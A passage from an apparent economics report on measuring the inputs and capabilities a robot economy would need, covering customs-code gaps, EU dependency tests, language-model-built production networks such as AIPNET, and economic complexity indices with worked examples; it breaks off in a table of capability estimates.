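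The stock numbers offer some evidence that designers reuse parts. According to NATO, nearly half of the components in new equipment already have a number, so a new aircraft or vehicle can add far fewer parts to the world's total than its parts list suggests. The rest don't necessarily require new capabilities either, since a bracket with a different hole pattern would get a new number.

### Rare inputs under "other"

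Every good that crosses a border must have a code, so each part of the HS ends with a category for whatever remains. These "other" categories hold minor goods of all kinds and new or specialised goods that few people trade. A count of codes therefore tends to overstate the variety of common goods that come in many sizes and understate the variety of uncommon inputs.

Germanium, a metal used in infrared lenses and optical fibre, had its own six-digit code in the 1990s, with less than $50 million in trade in 1998. The 2007 edition of the HS dropped the code, and unwrought germanium has since shared one with gallium, indium and several other metals. In 2023 China, the main producer of both germanium and gallium, restricted exports of both. Anyone using six-digit data to find out which countries depended on Chinese germanium would have found it combined with gallium and the other metals.

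Adding digits to customs codes separates out a product only if somebody requests a line for it. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2026) lists requests for separate lines for high-purity manganese sulphate, which is used in batteries, and for lithium enriched in lithium-7, which some nuclear reactors use to control the chemistry of their cooling water. In spring 2026, both were still part of broader categories, while ranunculus had had its own line for more than a year.

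The American rule about three traders makes this worse. An input that only two firms in the country import will normally have no line of its own, even if their factories cannot run without it. Such inputs are among those a study of bottlenecks most needs to identify.

### Products that come from few countries

Despite these gaps, governments use customs codes to look for dangerous dependence on foreign suppliers. A European Commission staff paper of 2021, *Strategic Dependencies and Capacities*, examined about 5,200 products with three tests. A product counted as a dependency if:

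- the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the EU's imports from outside the bloc, by country, was above 0.4
- more than half of all imports by EU countries came from outside the bloc
- those outside imports were worth more than the EU's exports of the same product.

If three countries supply 60, 20 and 20 percent of a product, the index is 0.44 and the product passes the first test. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the index is 0.38 and the product fails it. The third test is a rough check on whether Europe could replace the imports, based on the assumption that a region that exports a good can also make it.

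The Commission found 137 dependent products in industries it considered sensitive, such as health and energy-intensive manufacturing. They made up about 6 percent of the value of EU goods imports from outside the bloc, and about half of that value came from China. The Commission judged 34 of the 137 especially hard to replace. Arjona, Connell Garcia and Herghelegiu revised the method in *An enhanced methodology to monitor the EU's strategic dependencies and vulnerabilities* (2023) and found 204 dependent products.

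Either number is a small fraction of 5,200, which suggests that most products come from several places. But that inference is weaker than it looks, because concentration can disappear inside a code. The high-precision reducers that humanoid robots need share HS code 8483.40 with ordinary gears, gearboxes and ball screws. Suppose a region imports €9.5 billion of ordinary gears in equal amounts from ten countries, and €0.5 billion of precision reducers from just one of the ten. The index for the reducers is 1. The index for the whole code is

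0.145² + 9 × 0.095² = 0.10,

which is far below the threshold. The study would class the code as safe, and the robot factories would still depend on one country.

The tests also treat each country as one supplier, so they can miss a shared dependence further up the chain. Ten countries might each export a chip from plants that all buy the same chemical from one company, like the diamonds in Toyota's network. The tests can also exaggerate dependence on one country. A country may dominate exports of a product because its labour is cheap or its factories are large, even though dozens of others could make the same thing within a few months at a higher price. This concentration would matter little to a robot economy that needed the product enough to pay the higher price.

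A list of dependencies is therefore most useful for choosing which customs codes to investigate. Someone who knows the industry still has to work out what each code contains and how long a new producer would take to start up. Each list also applies to only one buyer, since a robot economy in China would depend on different imports from one in Germany. A list for the whole world would have to use exports, and economists also use export patterns to rank countries by complexity.

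### Goods that never cross a border

Trade data cover only goods shipped abroad, and many intermediate goods never leave the factory. A bearing ring that has been turned on a lathe but not yet heat-treated has no invoice, and neither does a special machine that a company builds for its own use. Goods that every country makes for itself may also be traded too little to keep a separate customs code. PRODCOM avoids part of this problem because it surveys production, but its categories are still close to those of customs.

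The HS also leaves out services, so it has codes for grinding machines but not for grinding. If a bearing company sends its rings to another firm for heat treatment, customs records will show the finished bearing and perhaps an imported furnace, but not the treatment. PRODCOM includes some industrial services, but not the design, programming and repair work that factories also need.

The lists also do not connect their entries. The schedule contains bearings, grinding machines and grinding wheels, but it does not indicate that making bearings requires the other two. Researchers have begun to use language models to fill in these missing links.

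Know-how is the hardest thing to capture with customs codes. The World Customs Organization advises anyone proposing a new code to describe a good's objective characteristics instead of its use, and to consider whether officers can identify the good at the border. A chip's defect rate does not meet that standard. The microcontrollers that Renesas made for cars therefore have the same six-digit code as consumer chips, even though the car chips' much lower defect rate helped make them so hard to replace.

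## Maps of which product needs which: networks drawn up by language models

Customs schedules don't show which goods are inputs to which others, and since 2023 several groups of researchers have tried to add those links. Fetzer, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Production Networks*, used a language model to list the inputs to every good in the Harmonized System. Others inferred the links from what firms or regions import and export. With a complete map, anyone could trace all the products needed to make a machine such as an industrial robot, including the production equipment.

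### Asking for 5,633 recipes

Fetzer and colleagues built their map, AIPNET, with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. For each six-digit product, they used one prompt to request up to 20 goods needed to make it and another to request up to 20 goods that it helps to make. Both prompts limited the answers to physical goods that countries trade. They ran each prompt ten times per product because the answers varied.

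GPT-4o tended to produce customs codes that don't exist, so it was prompted for descriptions in words instead. A second model turned each of these descriptions, and the official description of each code, into a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The program matched a description to a code when the cosine of the angle between their lists was at least 0.75.

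Because this step proposed inputs broadly, a pruning step followed. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, labelled each proposed pair 1 if the input could reasonably go into the product and 0 if not. The prompt included instructions not to confuse inputs with substitutes and to assign 0 when in doubt. Fetzer and colleagues then compared the ten runs and found that keeping only the links present in all ten gave the best network.

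Their summary table lists 5,633 products and 980,018 links, an average of 174 direct inputs per product. At the four-digit level, there are 1,190 products and 48,212 links, an average of 41 inputs per product. The table describes a "first iteration", and the final network is probably smaller. A chart shows how many products each type of good goes into, and even the most widely used type averages only about 120, which is too low to fit an overall average of 174.

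The average of 174 inputs per product is also more than four times the 40 answers the model gave for each product in one run, so a typical answer probably matched several product codes. The inputs of a wind generator, for example, include at least eight codes for copper and its alloys, among them billets, sheets and wire. Much of the apparent breadth therefore comes from counting one material in several forms.

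### Checking the links

To test AIPNET, Fetzer and colleagues merged its products into about 205 American industries and 263 Mexican product categories and compared the result with official input-output tables. When AIPNET's score for a pair of American industries was one standard deviation higher, the official figure for inputs per dollar of output was about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The Mexican results were similar. Rewiring AIPNET's links at random made the fit steadily worse, which suggests that the links are informative.

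AIPNET's links explain only a small part of the official figures, however. Rewiring every link lowered R², the share of variation explained, by no more than about 0.06 for the United States and 0.1 for Mexico. A close fit was unlikely because AIPNET records whether one good goes into another, while the tables record how much money changes hands. The American test is also partly circular, because Fetzer and colleagues used the American tables to decide how many of the ten runs a link had to appear in.

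The trade blockade that Saudi Arabia and its allies imposed on Qatar in 2017 provided a more independent test. If AIPNET's links are right, Qatar should have begun to import more of the inputs for goods it could no longer buy. At the four-digit level, imports of goods that had come entirely from the blockading countries fell by 44 percent, while imports of the inputs to those goods rose by 18 percent. The rise shrank towards zero as Fetzer and colleagues replaced AIPNET's links with random ones. At the six-digit level, the estimated rise was only about 6 percent and not statistically significant, which they attributed to noisy trade data. The evidence is therefore much better for the four-digit map, which covers 1,190 products, than for the six-digit map, which covers 5,633.

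### Inferring recipes from purchases

O’Clery, Radcliffe-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering the global production network from cross-border firm transactions*, worked from a billion international sales between 2021 and 2023, involving 20 million firms. For each pair of four-digit products they calculated

A(i,j) = (share of the makers of j that buy i) / (share of all firms that buy i).

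A link's ratio is the share of a product's makers that import an input, divided by the share of all firms that import it. If 60 percent of pump makers import bearings and 10 percent of all firms do, the ratio is 6. The main network keeps links that have a ratio of at least 2 and are based on at least two firms. Most products' input lists leave out cardboard boxes because nearly all firms buy them.

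This transaction map has about four times as many links as AIPNET, and the correlation between the two sets of links is at most about 0.35. The difference in size alone would keep the correlation below 0.5, even if the transaction map contained every AIPNET link. If both maps are treated as yes-or-no lists, and AIPNET links about 3 percent of all pairs, a correlation of 0.35 implies that the transaction map contains roughly three quarters of AIPNET's links. AIPNET would then lack about four fifths of the transaction map's links, with the largest gaps in food and chemicals.

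Some of those extra links are real inputs that GPT-4o left out, but others reflect unusual purchases. The transaction data made washing machines look like an input to semiconductors because chip firms short of components in 2022 and 2023 were buying washing machines and stripping out their chips. The data also omit anything a firm buys domestically, such as a brewery's water.

Karbevska and Hidalgo (2023) had no data on firms, so in *Mapping Global Value Chains at the Product Level* they used the trade of 306 regions in nine countries. For each product, they found the regions that export unusually large amounts of it and ranked the goods those regions import in unusually large amounts as candidate inputs. They then checked whether regions that import each candidate tend to export the product, and kept the best three candidates.

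For telephones, the method picked integrated circuits, electrical parts and LCD screens. But it also picked knitted gloves as an input to electrical ignition equipment and almonds as an input to light helicopters. In a sample of 50 machinery products, it found at least one correct input for 70 percent, compared with 30 percent for random picks. The random score implies that about one in nine products chosen at random counted as an input to a machine, which shows how loose the idea of an input is.

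Fessina, Tacchella and Zaccaria (2025) object in *Product-level value chains from firm data* that places with varied economies import and export many goods, so unrelated goods appear together. They instead matched the imports and exports of nearly all Italian trading firms, and linked two six-digit products when more firms imported one and exported the other than would be expected by chance.

Luo (2026), in *Modeling Bipartite Dynamic Networks*, derived the production chain for ships from the BEA's U.S. input-output tables and combined it with trade data to track countries' roles in shipbuilding. Every link in such a chain is based on recorded purchases rather than guesswork, but the chain cannot be more detailed than the roughly 400 industries in the tables. Applying it to Korean and Chinese shipyards also assumes that they use the same mix of inputs as American ones.

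### Which inputs are central?

Fetzer and colleagues scored each product's importance with a version of PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages. A product scores highly if it goes into many other high-scoring products, with extra weight for goods that are heavily traded or come from few sources. Between 2010 and 2022 the scores of integrated circuits and lithium compounds rose sharply, while those of crude oil, photographic film and typewriter parts fell. These changes come only from the trade data, because the recipes in AIPNET are fixed. Over the same period, China's imports shifted towards higher-scoring goods, while American imports shifted away from them.

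O'Clery and colleagues measured a product's centrality by counting how many of the shortest routes between other products pass through it. Pumps, taps, blades, motors, steel, plastics and packaging ranked near the top. A robot economy would have to make most of these early on, but few of them are likely to delay it. Centrality doesn't measure how hard a product is to make, and dozens of countries can make taps, for example.

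### Everything behind a robot

Tracing a product's inputs takes a simple search. The program lists the direct inputs, then the inputs of those inputs, and stops when a round adds nothing new. Suppose a map contained only these recipes, with steel and copper wire supplied from outside:

| Product | Direct inputs |
|---|---|
| Robot | reducer, motor, bearing |
| Reducer | steel, bearing, grinding machine |
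| Motor | steel, copper wire, bearing |
| Bearing | steel, grinding machine |
| Grinding machine | steel, motor, bearing |

The first round finds three products and the second adds steel, copper wire and the grinding machine. The third adds nothing, so six products lie upstream of the robot. Three of them form a loop, since motors need bearings, bearings need grinding machines, and grinding machines need motors. A program finds such loops by looking for groups in which every product is upstream of every other.

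Nobody seems to have published this count for a real industrial robot. On AIPNET, it would probably cover most of the catalogue. If each of 174 inputs had 174 different inputs, with no overlap, two rounds would reach more than 30,000 products, over five times the number of codes. The input lists overlap heavily, but the search is still unlikely to stop early. The same thing happened with the Japanese firms upstream of Toyota and with the non-zero entries in the Leontief inverse.

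Fessina and colleagues provide evidence that loops are the reason. They gave each product a trophic level, a measure from ecology that resembles the heights Nakatani and Aoki gave to Japanese firms. Raw inputs such as coarse animal hair are at level 1, and floating platforms are at 4.37. The product network scored 0.15 on their scale for how well a network sorts into levels, where 1 is a perfect hierarchy. Random networks score lower, but 0.15 is still low because even basic goods such as textile fibres need machinery and packaging equipment. When they merged the products into two-digit chapters, the hierarchy disappeared.

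Counting only direct inputs avoids the loops, but the answer then depends on the method:

| Map | Evidence | Products | Average direct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPNET, six digits | GPT-4o's answers | 5,633 | 174 |
| AIPNET, four digits | the same | 1,190 | 41 |
| Fessina and colleagues | Italian firms' trade | about 5,000 | 91 |
| Karbevska and Hidalgo | regions' trade | about 1,200 | 3, by design |

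### Inputs a product could use

In AIPNET's pruning step, a language model judged whether an input could reasonably go into a product, which is a weaker test than whether the product needs it. The wind generator's list has both copper sheets and aluminium sheets, although a designer can sometimes replace one metal with the other. Under Hausmann and Hidalgo's all-or-nothing rule, only indispensable inputs count. AIPNET does not distinguish inputs that are needed together from inputs that can replace each other, so its lists are too long for finding the fewest products a robot economy could manage with. It also gives each product a single worldwide recipe, although O'Clery and colleagues point out that American and Asian battery makers may use different ones.

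The lists are too short in other respects. AIPNET leaves out services, and the customs codes it relies on omit half-finished parts and group high-precision reducers with ordinary gears.

Whether to count equipment as an input depends on the question. Removing the grinding machine from the small example leaves five upstream products and no loop. An economy that reproduces itself must make grinding machines, but one machine can finish many thousands of bearings, whereas every bearing uses up steel. AIPNET records the machine and the steel the same way, without quantities. GPT-4o labeled each input it named as capital, intermediate or raw material, but the final links record only whether one product is an input to another. A United Nations classification that marks each customs code as a capital, intermediate or consumer good can partly restore the distinction, but it fails for goods such as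 electric motors, which can be a component of one product and part of the equipment that makes another.

Better prompts could fix several of these faults. Fetzer and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o for quantities, tolerances or alternatives, and today's models are much stronger. Checking the answers would be harder than getting them, because input-output tables do not contain these details. Researchers would need to compare the answers with parts lists and process plans from real factories.

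### Finer than customs codes

Newer maps have gained detail mostly by covering less. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to identify which of America's ten-digit customs codes cover goods used to build and run AI data centres. Such goods made up 23 percent of American imports in 2025. The customs system has more than three times as many codes as AIPNET, but the result is a list of products for one end use and doesn't link them to one another.

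In *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) mapped relations between semiconductor companies over time and found that the number of links fell by 9 percent during the 2022 chip shortage. Their map can identify a critical company such as Nvidia, but it connects companies, not products. Rolf and colleagues' network, built from car industry data, has about seven times as many product names as AIPNET, but they had to infer the products on most of its links.

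Fetzer and colleagues suggest that AIPNET could also help to map what countries are capable of making. One way to do this would be to group goods that need the same machines. Bearings, shafts and gears all need lathes, furnaces and grinding machines, so they would form one group, however many sizes of each are listed. This would remove much of the repetition in a product count. But it would also group a shaft ground to a tenth of a millimetre with one ground to a micrometre, because the lists of inputs for both include "grinding machine".

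## Economic complexity indices: what the scores rank

Grouping goods by the machines they need requires a list of inputs for every product, but economists can infer a country's capabilities from its exports without such lists. If a country exports jet engines, it must have the capabilities that jet engines require, even if nobody can name them. Hidalgo and Hausmann used this idea to build a score, the economic complexity index (ECI). They compare the method to inferring which Lego pieces are in each child's bucket from the models that all the children have built. Governments have adopted the ECI, and Hidalgo and Stojkoski note, for example, that raising economic complexity is the first mission of Malaysia's industrial master plan. But the ECI only ranks countries against one another and does not estimate how many capabilities each has.

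### Which exports count

The calculation starts from a table M with a row for each country and a column for each product. A cell is 1 if the country is a significant exporter of the product and 0 if it is not. The usual test is revealed comparative advantage (RCA), which the economist Béla Balassa proposed in 1965:

RCA(c,p) = (product p's share of country c's exports) / (product p's share of world exports).

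If pumps make up 4 percent of a country's exports and 1 percent of world exports, the country's revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in pumps is 4. Hidalgo and Hausmann enter a 1 in the table when RCA is at least 1.

A country's diversity, k(c), is the number of 1s in its row. A product's ubiquity, k(p), is the number of 1s in its column, or how many countries export it. In Hidalgo and Hausmann's data, Malaysia and Pakistan both have a diversity of 104. But an average of 18 countries export each of Malaysia's products, compared with 27.5 for Pakistan's, and the countries that also export Malaysia's products are more diversified than those that also export Pakistan's. Hidalgo and Hausmann conclude that Malaysia has more capabilities, since fewer countries can do what it does.

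RCA measures specialisation, so it understates what large economies can make. A country with 10 percent of world trade passes the test for a product only if it supplies at least 10 percent of that product's world exports, while a country with 0.1 percent of world trade needs only 0.1 percent. Tacchella, Cristelli and colleagues (2012) illustrate this in *A New Metrics for Countries’ Fitness and Products’ Complexity*. In 2010 Germany, France, Italy, Britain and Spain each passed for 400 to 500 of about 1,160 products, and at least one of the five passed for about 950. When Tacchella and colleagues treated the five as a single country, it passed for only about 600, even though the factories were the same.

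Export data also credit a country for parts it buys abroad. A country that assembles phones from imported chips counts as a phone exporter, even if it cannot make the chips.

### Three countries and three products

Suppose the world has three countries and three products. Country A exports castings, gears and precision reducers, B exports castings and gears, and C exports only castings. (Under the RCA test A would fail for at least one product, because no country can be more specialised than the world in everything. The example therefore counts any export.)

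| | Castings | Gears | Reducers | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ubiquity | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

Hidalgo and Hausmann's method first gives each product the average diversity of its exporters, which is 2 for castings, 2.5 for gears and 3 for reducers. It then replaces each country's number with the average of its products' numbers, and repeats both steps using the new numbers.

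| | Diversity | After one round | After two rounds | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.5 | 2.375 | 1.22 |
| B | 2 | 2.25 | 2.3125 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2.25 | −1.22 |

The numbers for all three countries converge on 2.33, and the gaps between them shrink to a quarter of their size in each round. Standardising the numbers (subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation) restores the gaps and gives the ECI. In this small example, the ECI is the same after every round and equals standardised diversity, but with real data the order of countries changes as the rounds go on.

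Linear algebra gives the end point directly. One full round multiplies the countries' numbers by a matrix whose entries are

M̃(c,c′) = (1/k(c)) · Σₚ M(c,p) · M(c′,p) / k(p).

Each entry is the probability of moving from country c to country c′ by picking one of c's products at random and then one of that product's exporters at random. For the example, the matrix is:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
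|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11/18 | 5/18 | 2/18 |
| B | 5/12 | 5/12 | 2/12 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An eigenvector is a set of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. Each row of this matrix adds up to 1, so multiplication leaves a set of equal numbers unchanged. That set is the first eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 1, and it can't rank countries because it gives them all the same score. The ECI is the second eigenvector, the pattern of differences between countries that fades most slowly under repeated multiplication.

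Here the second eigenvalue is 0.25 and the eigenvector is (2, −1, −4). As a check, averaging the scores of each product's exporters gives −1 for castings, 0.5 for gears and 2 for reducers. Averaging these over each country's exports gives 0.5 for A, −0.25 for B and −1 for C, each a quarter of the original score. The mean of 2, −1 and −4 is −1 and the standard deviation is 2.45, so the standardised scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The product scores form a companion measure, the product complexity index (PCI), on which reducers rank highest.

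The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, since (−2, 1, 4) satisfies the same equations as (2, −1, −4). The scores therefore separate country A from country C, but the algebra doesn't show which is more capable. Economists use outside information to choose the sign, usually so that diversified countries get the higher scores.

### Ten times as many capabilities

Suppose that castings need one capability, gears need that one and a second, and reducers need both and a third. Country A then has three capabilities, B has two and C has one. Now suppose that every product needs ten times as many capabilities, so castings need 10, gears 20 and reducers 30, and A, B and C have 30, 20 and 10. Each country still exports the same products, so the table, the matrix and the eigenvalue are the same, and the scores are again 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

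The scores can also change when capabilities do not. If customs officials split reducers into two codes, A gains a fourth product without gaining any capabilities. Its score rises to 1.34, B's falls from 0 to −0.27 and C's rises from −1.22 to −1.07. A score therefore depends on other countries' exports and on the list of products. *Economic Complexity Alignment and Sustainable Development* (2025) explains that economists standardise the scores for this reason. The average is always zero, and a country's ECI can fall even when it adds capabilities, because others added more.

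The difficulty goes deeper than the standardisation. Gomez-Lievano (2018), in *Methods and Concepts in Economic Complexity*, models the chance that a firm can make a product that needs M capabilities. Leaving aside what the entrepreneur can do alone, the chance is roughly

e^(−M(1 − r)),

where r is the probability that the firm's city can provide any given capability. The number of capabilities appears only multiplied by the chance that one is missing. A product that needs 10 capabilities, each missing 10 percent of the time, succeeds 35 percent of the time. One that needs 100 capabilities, each missing 1 percent of the time, succeeds 37 percent of the time. Data on who makes what can hardly distinguish the two cases, even though an engineer building a robot economy from scratch would have ten times as many capabilities to set up in one as in the other.

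Inoua (2023), in *A simple measure of economic complexity*, reaches the same limit with a different model, in which capabilities combine at random. Each capability added to a combination multiplies the chance that it yields a real product by a factor π. A country with K capabilities can then make

D = (1 + π)^K

products, so K is the logarithm of D divided by the logarithm of 1 + π. In 2018 the United States exported at least some of all 772 products in Inoua's list, and Chad exported 120. If π is 1, the United States has about 10 capabilities and Chad 7. If π is 0.1, they have about 70 and 50, and if π is 0.01, about 670 and 480. The American number is 1.39 times Chad's in every case, but nothing in the country totals reveals π. The United States has also reached the end of the list, and a longer list would raise its total.

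Hidalgo and Stojkoski show that if all products depended on a single capability, the ECI would sort countries into two groups with only average countries between them. Real scores form a continuous range, so production must depend on several capabilities. The ECI is little help in estimating how many, because in their simulations it ranks countries correctly whether the model has 2 capabilities or 60. In *Measuring the Intangibles*, Cristelli, Gabrielli and colleagues (2013) use exports because they consider it impossible to list all of a country's capabilities. Estimating the total requires further assumptions about how products combine capabilities.

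### Adding instead of averaging

Tacchella and colleagues accept the idea that exports reveal capabilities but reject the averages. Their alternative gives each country a fitness F and each product a complexity Q:

F(c) = Σₚ M(c,p) · Q(p)

Q(p) = 1 / Σ_c [M(c,p) / F(c)].

All values start at 1, and after each round the program divides them by their average so that they don't grow or shrink without limit. The first equation adds up a country's products, so another export always raises its score. The ECI takes an average instead, so a country that adds a simple export to its advanced ones lowers its score.

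The second equation gives most weight to a product's weakest exporter. Tacchella and colleagues illustrate this with made-up fitness values of 4 for the United States, 3 for Austria, 0.5 for Mexico and 0.1 for Kazakhstan:

| Countries that make the product | Average fitness | Complexity Q |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Austria | 3.50 | 1.71 |
| United States, Mexico | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| United States, Austria, Mexico | 2.50 | 0.39 |
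| United States, Kazakhstan | 2.05 | 0.098 |

If Austria starts to make a product that the United States and Mexico already make, the average rises from 2.25 to 2.50, which implies that the product has become harder to make. Q falls slightly, which makes more sense when another country has managed to make it. Rich countries export almost everything, so production in the United States is weak evidence that a product is hard to make. If Kazakhstan makes it too, it is probably easy to make.

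In the example with castings, gears and reducers, the fitness of A, B and C is 1.5, 1 and 0.5 after one round and 2.02, 0.74 and 0.23 after three. The order is the same as under the ECI, but the gaps widen. With further rounds, the fitness of B and C approaches zero because A makes a product that they cannot. Tacchella and colleagues report stable results with real trade data, but the example shows that a fitness of 2 does not mean twice as many capabilities as a fitness of 1.

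The choice between fitness and the ECI matters a great deal for large economies. In 2010 China ranked 2nd by fitness and 29th by the ECI, one place above Panama. Japan ranked first by the ECI with about 300 products, while China, Germany, Italy and the United States each had 450 to 500. Several oil exporters, including Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, ranked more than 70 places higher by the ECI than by fitness. Few countries export oil, so the ECI's averaging can give a country a high score for having a rare natural resource rather than rare skills.

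Tacchella and colleagues call China's 29th place unrealistic. That is a reasonable criticism of a measure of industrial strength, but it depends on already knowing the right ranking. Hidalgo and Stojkoski consider it a merit of the ECI that small, sophisticated and somewhat specialised economies such as Singapore, Switzerland and Finland score highly. Fitness is the better guide to where the industries for a robot economy already exist together, because a robot economy needs castings as much as reducers and gains nothing from a high average. But fitness has no units either, and multiplying every product's capabilities by ten would leave it unchanged.

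### Capabilities or similar exports?

Hidalgo and Hausmann interpret the ECI as an indirect measure of a country's capabilities. As evidence, they counted the job types American industries use to make each product and found that countries with higher scores export products that need more of them. The test assumes that every country uses the same mix of workers as the United States. They argue that this biases the result against their interpretation, because poorer countries often use fewer specialised workers for the same task.

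Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym (2019) show in *Interpreting economic complexity* that the same calculation is a standard way of dividing a network into two groups. The network links countries that export the same products, with more weight on products that few others export. The method looks for two balanced groups with as little similarity between them as possible. Finding the best division exactly is too hard for large networks, but the second eigenvector gives an approximate answer, with positive scores in one group and negative scores in the other. In the three-country example, the raw scores of 2, −1 and −4 put A in one group and B and C in the other.

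The ECI is more informative as a line that places countries with similar exports close together than as a division into two groups, because real exports do not split cleanly. Rich countries, which tend to export machinery and chemicals, are near one end, while many countries near the other end export farm goods and raw minerals. The mathematics does not require the line to follow income or skill.

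The proof also corrected a common description of the ECI as a measure of diversity. Multiplying each country's diversity by its raw score and adding up the results always gives zero. In the example,

3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−4) = 0.

Diversity and the ECI are still perfectly correlated in the example, and they also rise together in real export data. But in British data on local jobs, places with higher ECI scores have less diverse industries.

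The ECI can rank manufacturing near the bottom. Mealy and colleagues list the highest and lowest product scores calculated from jobs instead of exports. Among American occupations, lawyers and actors are near the top. The bottom ten include welders, millwrights, workers who set up grinding machines, and a group that contains semiconductor processors. A robot economy would need most of these ten occupations, but it wouldn't need lawyers. Among British industries, reinsurance ranks first and basic iron and steel is in the bottom ten. These rankings reflect which activities cluster in the same places as law and finance.

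Hidalgo and Stojkoski answer the question of meaning with a model. Country c has a capability with probability r(c), and product p requires it with probability q(p). Output is proportional to the chance that the country is not missing something the product needs:

Y(c,p) = 1 − q(p) · (1 − r(c)).

They put this output through the RCA formula and find that RCA is at least 1 exactly when

(r(c) − average r) · (q(p) − average q) ≥ 0.

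Countries with an above-average chance of having the capability specialise in products that are more likely than average to need it, and the rest specialise in the remaining products. The second eigenvector separates these two groups of countries. In an example with five countries and six products, the middle country has exactly average capability and passes the revealed comparative advantage (RCA) test for all six products, while the others pass for three each. The middle country is the most diverse, but it scores 0, between the two stronger countries at 1 and the two weaker ones at −1.

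Hidalgo and Stojkoski tested more capabilities by simulating 100 countries, 1,000 products and 10 capabilities, where a product could need all 10 at once. The ECI ranked the countries perfectly by r, the probability that a country has a capability. Diversity peaked at an r of about 0.8 and then fell, because the most capable countries specialised in demanding products. They therefore conclude that the ECI rises with the probability of having capabilities but does not measure diversity.

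The result holds only if capabilities tend to go together, so that a country that is good at grinding is usually good at casting and chemistry as well. When Hidalgo and Stojkoski mixed random numbers into each country's probabilities, the ECI still tracked average capability at 60 percent random, but the relationship broke down at about 65 percent. The assumption may fit today's countries fairly well, since schools, roads and courts help most industries. It would fit a robot economy less well if its planners chose capabilities one by one and left out textiles, medicine and food.

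The two interpretations are compatible, because Mealy and colleagues prove what the calculation does to any table, while Hidalgo and Stojkoski show what it would recover from a table produced by their model. Testing whether real exports come from anything like that model requires a measure of capabilities that does not depend on exports.

There is little independent evidence that the economic complexity index (ECI) measures countries' capabilities. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) infers each country's capabilities rather than observing them, and finds that their number correlates with the ECI at more than 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 would leave three quarters of the variation unexplained. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) uses the ECI as a stand-in for capabilities, citing earlier theoretical work as justification, so its results cannot independently confirm that the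 ECI measures them.

### What the scores predict

The strongest argument for the ECI has been its link to economic growth. Hidalgo and Hausmann estimated the equation

log(GDP at end / GDP at start) = a + b₁ · GDP + b₂ · k(N) + b₃ · k(N+1),

where GDP is income per person and k(N) is the country's number after N averaging steps, two of which make one full round. They measured everything on the right-hand side at the start of the period. The later steps predicted growth better than simple diversity and ubiquity did. The result held for the twenty years from 1985 to 2005, for two ten-year periods and for four five-year periods, and it outperformed the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of export concentration.

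For the twenty-year test, Hidalgo and Hausmann used the 18th and 19th steps, measured in 1985. Countries that were poorer than expected from their exports tended to grow faster. Their explanation is that these countries had not yet made all the products their capabilities allowed. However, they fitted the regression to growth between 1985 and 2005 and then compared its predictions with that same growth, so the result shows a good fit to the past but is weaker evidence that the regression can forecast growth.

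The number of products a country exports may predict income as well as the complexity indices do. Inoua compared the logarithm of this number with the ECI and fitness, allowing for income from natural resources. It explained countries' ranking by GDP and by GDP per person better than either index. The count includes every export, however small, so part of its fit with total GDP may only reflect that large economies export a little of everything.

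Tacchella and colleagues left a systematic test of the link between fitness and growth to later work, but they compared four large emerging economies. Between 1995 and 2010, China rose from 13th to 2nd by fitness, and India's fitness also increased as its GDP grew. Brazil and Russia grew while their fitness fell, and Tacchella and colleagues attributed this growth to rising raw material prices. Both economies shrank in 2015 after commodity prices dropped, which is consistent with that explanation, though two countries are a small sample.

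Hidalgo and Hausmann's last test concerns products instead of income, so it is more relevant to how an economy gains capabilities. They looked at goods in which a country's RCA rose from below 0.1 in 1992 to at least 1 by 2000. The diversity and average ubiquity of a country's exports in 1992 predicted how rare its new exports would be. Countries that already made many uncommon goods added more of them, while countries with few capabilities mostly added goods that many others made. People had to learn each new skill during those eight years, and an economy that could copy trained robots might move into unfamiliar products much faster.

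## Estimates of the number of capabilities: 65 to 80, or 444

A few studies, unlike the economic complexity indices, give a number of capabilities. Hausmann and Hidalgo used export data to estimate that the world has 65 to 80 capabilities. Schetter and colleagues worked with 444, the number of occupations in their data on American mines and factories. The figures differ mainly because the studies count different units, and neither figure comes from a list of what production physically requires.

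### Capabilities drawn at random

Hausmann and Hidalgo start from their all-or-nothing rule and suppose that N capabilities exist in the world. Each country independently has each capability with probability r, and each product independently needs each capability with probability q. They look for the values of N, r and q that make the model's exports resemble real exports, without naming any of the capabilities.

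The first thing to match is density, the share of all country-product pairs in which the country exports the product. An average product needs qN capabilities. A country has any one of them with probability r, so it has all of them with probability

density = r^(qN).

In customs data for 232 countries and 5,109 products, the density is 8.5 percent. The best fit has N = 70, r = 0.89 and q = 0.30. An average product needs 0.30 × 70, or about 21 capabilities, and the chance that a country has all of them is 0.89²¹, or roughly 8.5 percent. A typical country in this model has 62 of the 70 capabilities but makes only about one product in twelve.

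The formula is an approximation because it treats every product as needing the average number of capabilities. A capability blocks a product only if the product needs it and the country lacks it, so the exact density is (1 − q(1 − r))^N, or about 9.4 percent with these values.

Density alone cannot determine three unknowns, so Hausmann and Hidalgo also fitted the model to two other patterns. The first is that diversified countries tend to export products that few others export. The model reproduces this well for a wide range of values, with r above 0.7 and N above 30. The second is the distribution of proximity, which is the probability that a country exporting one of two products also exports the other (the lower probability if the order matters). They simulated the model many times and compared its distribution of proximities with the real one. A range of values again fitted well, but only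 a small region fitted both patterns.

They repeated this with an older, coarser product list, the Standard International Trade Classification (SITC), and with two cut-offs for how much revealed comparative advantage (RCA) a country needs to count as an exporter.

| Product list | RCA cut-off | Density | N | r | q | Capabilities per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
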